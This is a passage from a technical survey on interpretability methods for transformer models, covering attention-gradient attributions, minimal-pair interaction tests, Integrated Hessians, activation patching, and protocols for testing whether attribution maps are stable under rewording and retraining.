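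The product is also a first-order measure, meaning that it uses gradients but not how those gradients change. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, make this explicit. They write the class score as a function $g$ of one head's attention matrix $A$ and approximate it by

$$g(A) \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

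Each attention weight contributes a separate term to this sum, even if the real model combines them in a more complicated way.

Eggen and colleagues drop the negative gradients, as Grad-SAM does, and use the products to compute Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over many sets of other tokens. In one of their versions, the value of a set is the sum of its tokens' separate scores for the connection from [CLS]. A token then adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value equals its original score and the averaging adds no information about context. The interaction between any two tokens is 0, whatever the transformer does.

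*Order in the Court* (2021) lists later attempts to make attention more useful as an explanation, including guided training, sparser weights and methods that account for the size of the vectors being averaged. It also repeats Bastings and Filippova's question of why anyone needs attention for this purpose when saliency methods exist.

Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the answer, which gives attention a correct target. They found that training can produce models that answer accurately while their attention fails to identify that part, and that methods encouraging sparse attention reduced this problem.

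Others still use attention but add a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, then removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the predictions change. This is a reasonable test of whether those sentences matter. Testing for context use would also require removing sentences in pairs and comparing the joint effect with the separate effects.

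### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a single word. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes suggest changing "France" to "Italy" in "The capital of France is" and checking that the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This shows that the country name matters, but not that the model uses "capital", because a model that says "Paris" whenever it reads "France" would also pass. To test whether it uses "capital", the researcher could repeat the pair with "language" in its place and check that the model no longer answers "Paris" for France.

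Testing for an interaction therefore takes two pairs, or four sentences. Suppose a sentiment model gives these log-odds for "positive":

| Sentence begins | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| The film was really | 3 | −3 |
| The film was not | −2 | 1 |

Changing "bad" to "good" raises the score by 6 after "really" and lowers it by 3 after "not", so the interaction is −3 − 6 = −9. An additive model might score "not good" at −1 and "not bad" at −7, so the same change would raise the score by 6 in both contexts. That model also correctly classifies "The film was not good" as negative, so getting that one sentence right is no evidence that a model handles negation.

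Even a large interaction between two words may reflect only that both occur in the same text. Model B, for example, responds to "not" and "good" wherever they appear. A stricter test compares two sentences that have the same words but differ in what "not" applies to, such as "The film was good but not long" and "The film was long but not good". Any model that ignores word order gives both sentences the same score.

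Minimal pairs provide strong evidence about behaviour with little compute, since each item takes four forward passes. They also require no access to the model's internals. Most of the effort goes into writing good sentences. The edits should keep the text natural and, where possible, the token count constant. Researchers also need many items with different words. If the interactions have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, 200 independent items give a standard error of about 0.14.

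Edits that should not matter, such as replacing "really" with "truly", are a useful control. If they produce interactions nearly as large as "not" does, the result may be due to general sensitivity to wording. Minimal pairs also can't show which layer combines the words, because a model may combine "not" and "good" in its first layer or its last and produce the same four scores.

### Interaction scores

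Writing four versions is practical for a chosen pair of words, but a 50-word sentence has 1,225 pairs. Interaction scores estimate all of them for an existing input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced one called Integrated Hessians. Integrated gradients gives each feature an importance score, and Integrated Hessians applies the same method to that score, to find out how much another feature contributed to it. For two different features $i$ and $j$, input $x$ and baseline $b$, the result is

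$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\; f_{ij}\big(b+st\,(x-b)\big)\,ds\,dt$$

The second derivative of the score, $f_{ij}$, measures how the gradient for one feature changes when the other feature changes. In model A it is always 0, so the method finds no interaction. In model B it is always 1, and with a baseline of 0 for both words, the formula gives $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 1/4$. The method therefore distinguishes the models using a single sentence and its baseline.

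The number differs from the interaction defined earlier. The two cross terms in B add up to 1/2, while the four scores give an interaction of 1. The other half appears as separate effects of 1/4 for each word, although neither word alone raises the score. This happens because all the terms, including the separate effects, must add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. It is safer to use the pairwise scores to find and rank pairs, and then use four inputs to measure the size of an interaction.

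Janizek and colleagues give another example in which ordinary importance scores fail. An XOR network has a high output when exactly one of two features is on and a low output otherwise. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both features are off as when both are on. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction only when both are on, because each feature then cancels the effect of the other. The second derivative at the input alone would miss this interaction, because the trained network's output is flat there. Integrating from the baseline covers the region where the output changes.

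Two sentiment models gave opposite predictions for "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad", and it lacked the positive interaction between "not" and "bad" that the sentence required. Anyone claiming that a model is context-aware should therefore state which interaction they expect and its sign.

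In simulations where the researchers knew which pairs of features mattered, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions faster than three of four alternatives. The fourth, based on Shapley values, needed far more computation. Even an approximate version would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features. Integrated Hessians also passed the two randomisation tests.

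The method needs access to gradients and many calculations along the path from the baseline. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist. The researcher therefore first has to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, which requires no retraining. The result can also depend on the baseline, and points between a baseline and a word's embedding may not correspond to any real word, a problem that Bau Lab notes for integrated gradients.

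### Interventions inside the model

After finding an interaction, a researcher can intervene in the network to help locate where it arises, for example by blocking attention between two positions. In the sentiment example, the researcher could zero out the attention weights from "good" or "bad" to "not" in one layer, rescale the remaining weights, and recompute all four scores. If the interaction shrinks from −9 to −2, most of it depends on that connection.

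Blocking attention to "not" might lower the score for one sentence by removing the word's separate effect, so measuring the interaction is also important. Blocking other connections, such as those to "the", provides a baseline for the damage that blocking causes in general. A null result is less informative, since "not" may reach the classifier through another token or another layer.

The other option, usually called activation patching, is to copy an internal representation from one run to another. The researcher runs the model on "The film was not good", stores the activations at "good" in layer 6, and inserts them at the same position during a run on "The film was really good". If the prediction becomes negative, those activations already contain enough information about "not" to change it. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where in the network that information reaches "good".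 Path patching, which Bau Lab recommends for checking whether particular attention heads compute something, limits the change to chosen routes through the network.

These methods come closest to testing a claim about a particular attention head or layer, but they require full access to the model and many runs. For an eight-token sentence, patching each position in each layer of BERT-base takes 96 runs per pair, and testing each head takes 144. An intervention can also put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Copying activations from another natural sentence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the rest of the network is still processing the original sentence.

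### A method that claims context-aware attributions

*Explainable AI* introduced Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) in February 2026. The method combines integrated gradients with attention gradients in each layer, averages over heads, adds a term for each token's connection to itself, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The paper does not treat raw attention as a faithful explanation, and it cites Jain and Wallace as well as Serrano and Smith.

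On film reviews, CA-LIG's highest-scoring words overlapped more than those of competing methods with the words people had marked as reasons for the label. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible, but a classifier that ignores context and adds up fixed word scores could do well on this measure by highlighting "worst" and "lame", which people would probably mark too.

The paper also interprets example maps as showing links between distant words, such as "evidence" with "bible" and "return" with "christ" in a post about Christianity. But the published figure has one colour per word, and two brightly coloured words could come from model A as easily as from model B. Another case study follows the scores for "This movie was absolutely amazing" through BERT's 12 layers. The scores peak at layers 4, 8 and 12, while attention to [CLS] stays fairly steady. This pattern is interesting,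 but it comes from one sentence with no altered version for comparison.

CA-LIG's deletion and insertion tests use images. Adding each method's highest-scoring patches to a blurred image gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.617 for CA-LIG and 0.424 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). Removing them gave 0.215 for CA-LIG and 0.374 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). These results support the measurement premise for the image model tested.

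None of this evidence shows that a text model used context, so "context-aware" describes only the explanation. To support a claim about the model, researchers could test whether CA-LIG scores on four-sentence sets change more where the measured interaction is larger. They could also compare a model trained to depend on word order with one that can't use it. With the paper's 50 integration steps, each map for BERT-base takes about 600 forward and backward passes, while measuring one interaction directly takes four forward passes.

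### Attending to the right evidence and answering wrongly

A model can also attend to the right part of the input and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In the models' deeper layers, image patches inside the boxes received much more attention than those outside, whether the answer was right or wrong.

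The researchers conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention results alone support the narrower conclusion that those layers drew more on the right positions. The vectors at those positions may have lacked a detail the answer required, such as a digit in a receipt.

To test whether the attention was useful, Liu and colleagues selected the layers whose attention best matched the boxes on about 100 examples. They averaged and smoothed those layers' attention, darkened the parts of the image that received little of it, and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. A Grad-CAM-based method that masks irrelevant regions also improved accuracy for every model, but usually by less.

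The improvement is good evidence that attention can locate useful parts of an image, but weaker evidence that each model had located them itself. Four of the eight models, including the one that improved most, used attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting their own took too much memory. The four models that used their own attention improved by 4.6 to 6.5 points. Part of the gain may also have come from the new prompt, which told models to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region.

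*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar mismatch in text, using instructions not to produce a certain word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the banned word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which doesn't measure how the model uses the information.

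The same comparison would be useful for a Grad-CAM map said to explain how a model handles negation. A researcher could collect sentences the model gets right and others it gets wrong, match them for length and wording, and compare the raw scores for "not". If the scores are about the same in both groups, strong colour on "not" can't explain why the model succeeded.

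## Testing whether attention is stable

A researcher who calls a model's attention stable may mean any of four things. Evidence for one of them doesn't support the others.

| What stays similar | What this would show, if the map is faithful |
|---|---|
| Maps of a text and its rewordings | The model relies on the same evidence however someone phrases it |
| Maps from models trained with different random seeds | This data and training method generally lead to the same evidence |
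| Maps from different layers of one model | The result doesn't depend on the layer the researcher picked |
| Maps before and after fine-tuning | The extra training changed little about which words the model relies on |

A random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Models trained with different seeds may be equally accurate but rely on different words, so their heatmaps can differ and still be faithful. Fine-tuning often has to change what a model relies on, so a heatmap that changes after fine-tuning is not in itself a fault.

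Comparisons between layers are harder to interpret. Skip connections copy much of one layer's activations into the next, so maps from neighbouring layers may agree for that reason alone. Maps from distant layers may disagree because the layers hold different kinds of information, as Han and colleagues note.

### Maps that hardly ever change

A map that always marks the same positions, such as the first and last words, is perfectly stable in all four senses but gives the reader no information about the model. Formal requirements don't rule out such maps. Tomsett and colleagues point out that giving every pixel the same score satisfies three common requirements, including that the map should change smoothly with the input.

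Some real methods have a milder form of this problem. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on 20-token sequences with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing, so the highest-scoring token should have appeared equally often at every position.

The researchers combined ten training runs and measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 for BERT and 0.16 for ModernBERT. The preference also depended on the data. Plain gradients on ModernBERT scored only 0.05 when the sequences contained many different punctuation marks.

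### Reading the map together with the prediction

A constant map can look stable, so a stability test also has to record what happens to the prediction. *SEAT* (2022) alters words or adds noise to their embeddings, and measures changes in the map and the prediction separately. The map alone, the prediction alone, both, or neither may change.

| Map | Prediction | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Consistent with stable evidence, but also with a constant map |
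| Changes | Stays | The model found other evidence for the same answer, or the map is unreliable; removing the newly marked words can help to decide |
| Changes | Changes | Consistent with a faithful map, if the words whose scores changed also affect the prediction |
| Stays | Changes | Counts against the explanation, because the map missed whatever changed the answer |

The last row has two exceptions. First, if the log-odds of "positive" move from 0.1 to −0.1, the predicted class flips but the model's output has barely changed, so a nearly identical map is reasonable. Second, an added word can account for the flip by itself. In a model that adds up fixed word scores, inserting "not" doesn't change the other words' scores, so the flip comes entirely from the score of "not".

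As in a randomisation test, the researcher should compute both maps for the same class, even if the prediction flips.

### Changes that come from the display

Suppose three words have raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, displays them as 0, 0.33 and 1. If someone adds a word that scores 2.0, the third word loses most of its colour even though its raw score is still 0.4, because its displayed score falls from 1 to (0.4 − 0.1)/(2.0 − 0.1), or 0.16.

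The same thing happens with overlap measures that set their threshold as a fraction of the highest score. At a threshold of 15%, the original map colours all three words. The added word raises the cut-off from 0.06 to 0.3, so the new map colours only the third word and the added word. The two maps share one of the four coloured words, an overlap of 0.25.

A better measure is the rank correlation over the words both texts share, using the scores from before scaling and the ReLU. In this example, the three words keep their order, so the correlation is 1. Researchers should also report the unnormalised scores, because the correlation would still be 1 if all three scores fell to a tenth of their values.

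To do this, the researcher has to match words between the two texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) matches the tokens of active and passive versions of a sentence and then computes Spearman's correlation. For synonyms, *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) pairs words by tracking which word replaced which.

Without this pairing, a harmless replacement looks like a large change. If the top three words are "awful", "plot" and "acting" before the edit and "dreadful", "plot" and "acting" after it, the overlap is only 0.5. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) calls some standard measures too sensitive for this reason and adjusts them for how similar the paired words are in meaning.

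### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two maps that each colour half of a sentence will share some words even if they are unrelated. Suppose one colours a share $p$ of the words and the other independently colours a share $q$. They have a share $pq$ in common, and together they cover $p+q-pq$, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

The table shows this chance level alongside the overlaps from the legal-text study by Górski and colleagues. The calculation uses the average shares they published for a threshold of 0.15.

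| Embeddings compared | Shares of coloured words | Chance level | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (GoogleNews) and BERT | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Law2vec and BERT | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| word2vec (CourtListener, 200 numbers) and Law2vec | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| word2vec (CourtListener, 768 numbers) and DistilBERT | 0.48, 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

These chance levels are approximate because the shares vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.3. For the first pair, the chance level is about 0.3 if the two shares vary independently and about 0.4 if they rise and fall together. The reported 0.49 is above both, but the last pair's 0.44 could be due to chance.

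The chance level also helps when comparing thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.5 hardly changes the gap between the first pair's overlap and the chance level. The overlap falls from 0.49 to 0.30, but the chance level also falls, from 0.34 to 0.17, because the maps colour fewer words.

The formula assumes that neither map favours particular positions, but a measured baseline avoids this assumption. *AtomEx* (2026), which explains image models, compares the regions marked by models trained with three different seeds. The overlap was 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses. The baseline overlap, with the second map taken from a different image of the same class, was only 0.16 and 0.17.

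A researcher can compare each text's map, position by position, with the map of an unrelated text of the same length. If the maps always mark the same positions, a text's map will match the unrelated text's map as well as it matches the map of a rewording. This comparison would reveal that problem, but shuffling the scores within a text would not.

### Experiments with reworded texts

The largest recent test found that rewordings rarely changed the most important word, but other edits often did. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored each word by how far the probability of the predicted class fell without it. Their flip rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changed after an edit. They tested six models on film reviews and news items, with 200 texts for each model and dataset.

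| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Llama and Qwen, 7 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| All edits, including typos | 0.470 | 0.125 |

The pattern was similar when the researchers kept only cases where the label did not change. The flip rates in these cases were about 0.47 for the two smaller models and 0.075 to 0.133 for the larger ones. The top five words before and after an edit overlapped by about 0.61 for the smaller models and 0.85 to 0.89 for the larger ones.

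Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger text generators have more stable explanations, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. They list the smaller models as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and don't describe any training for the three tasks. RoBERTa's predicted label never changed, even after deletions and shuffling. A classifier whose final layer was never trained on the task could produce that result by giving nearly every text the same label.

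The flip rate has two weaknesses. The formula as written compares positions, so deleting an earlier word can count as a flip even if the same word stays on top. It also breaks ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes its probability, the first word ranks highest both times and the explanation looks perfectly stable. This may have lowered the flip rates of the larger models.

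The explanation method matters too. On 180 cases with BERT, the flip rate was 0.589 for single-word deletion and 0.744 for LIME.

Testing with ordinary rewordings doesn't show how much a map can change while the predicted class stays the same. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for word replacements that changed the map but not the predicted class. In two published examples with integrated gradients, the correlations between the original and altered maps were −0.07 and 0.18. In the first, the model's probability for its answer fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

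Some of those replacements change the meaning, such as "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", so some change in the map is reasonable. But *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) also found that integrated gradients changed heavily after misspellings and synonym replacements. Both studies searched for edits that disrupt the explanations, so their results are compatible with the low flip rates for ordinary rewordings.

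Some "stability scores" compare different texts rather than a text with its own rewording. The score in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the average similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of different texts with the same label. Two reviews can be negative for different reasons and in different places, so a low score on this measure is not evidence of instability.

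### Experiments with retrained models

The task strongly affects how much maps vary between training runs. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models on each dataset, changing only the seed. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output to the words, and correlated each model's map with the average map of the others.

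In the simplest task, each ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. The models agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the relevance on the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the correlation fell to about 0.7.

An agreement of 0.7 is surprisingly high, since there was no longer a telling word to mark. Average scores were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, so part of the agreement seems to come from a shared tendency to give certain positions high scores. This is the constant-map problem again.

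A high average correlation can also hide disagreement about the words that matter most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a small test on ten sentences, using five DistilBERT models fine-tuned on film reviews with different seeds. Each token's score was the attention it received, averaged over all heads and layers. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.956 after one pass through the training data and 0.965 after three. Yet the order of "not" and "bad" often differed between models, with a flip rate of 40%.

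Such a reversal may be trivial if the two words have nearly equal scores. For noise that follows a normal distribution, the paper gives the flip rate as

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two scores, $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between training runs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, the order flips in about 31% of runs, and if it is twice $\sigma$, in about 2%. On tables of numerical data, the formula fitted well once $\Delta$ was at least half of $\sigma$.

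Averaging the maps of many retrained models gives a steadier ranking. But the average describes what this training usually produces, so it can't replace a map of the particular model someone is using.

Attention weights vary more when models don't share their pre-training. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of small language models from scratch and matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The layer 1 score may overstate stability, because heads in early layers also resembled one another within the same model, which makes a good match easy to find.

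Fine-tuning seems to change attention less than a new seed does. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), the per-token attention profiles of base models and their instruction-tuned versions agreed at 0.97. Pythia models that differed only in the pre-training seed agreed at 0.82, though this was measured on longer texts, so the comparison isn't exact. Models from different laboratories, with different data and tokenizers, agreed at 0.76, which is a more useful baseline for the 0.97 than zero.

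Some earlier studies had found that explanations vary with the random seed. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports this for attention, gradients and LIME. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that the changes were limited, though larger in longer sentences.

### Why the threshold has to come first

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked gradient × input maps of 500 texts over five epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning. "Drift" is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of successive epochs. The maps count as stable from the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive drifts is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. They met this criterion at epoch 3 in all eight combinations of model, dataset and training condition.

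With five epochs, the rule always gives epoch 3 if drift falls steadily, because the median of the four drifts is the average of the middle two, which belong to epochs 3 and 4. If the drifts are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the median and the average for epochs 3 and 4 are both 0.25. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rule also gives epoch 3, although the maps are still changing drastically. A threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.25, would distinguish the two runs, because the second run's drift never falls that low.

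### A worked protocol

None of these rewording and retraining experiments used Grad-CAM, so a claim that a Grad-CAM map is stable needs its own test. One such claim is that a sentiment classifier's map is stable when someone rewords a review without changing its meaning.

1. **Fix the map.** Choose the layer, the score and the treatment of word pieces in advance. Use the class predicted for the original review throughout.
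2. **Choose the number of texts.** Take 400 reviews that played no part in choosing the settings, each with at least ten words that will survive rewording. If the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3 between texts, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±0.03. A pilot with 50 other reviews can check that assumption.
3. **Write the rewordings.** Make one version with synonyms and one paraphrase of each review. Ask two people to reject any that change the meaning, before anyone computes a map.
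4. **Add controls.** Pair each review with an unrelated one of the same length and compare their maps position by position. Also make a version that replaces one important word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", to check that the map can respond.
5. **Measure.** Compute the rank correlation on matched words before the ReLU, and record the raw scores and the change in log-odds. Report cases where a harmless rewording changed the prediction separately.
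6. **Compute the intervals.** Resample whole reviews with their rewordings, because two versions of one review are not independent. If the claim also covers retraining, repeat the test with at least five seeds and report each model's result.
7. **Set the failure criterion.** Write it down before looking at any results.

The researcher might decide that the claim fails unless the lower ends of three 95% intervals meet these limits:

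- the average correlation for rewordings is at least 0.6;
- it exceeds the correlation for unrelated reviews by at least 0.3;
- in reviews where the opposite word flips the prediction, its raw score is lower than the original word's in at least 80% of cases.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, and a legal or medical use may call for stricter ones.

Suppose the rewordings have an average correlation of 0.78 (interval 0.75 to 0.81). The opposite words flip 300 predictions, and the score falls in 88% of those cases (interval 84% to 92%). Both results pass. But the maps of unrelated reviews have a correlation of 0.55, so the difference is only 0.23 (interval 0.20 to 0.26). The claim fails because much of the agreement comes from positions that the map favours in any review. The researcher could subtract the average score at each position, but the second test would need 400 new reviews.
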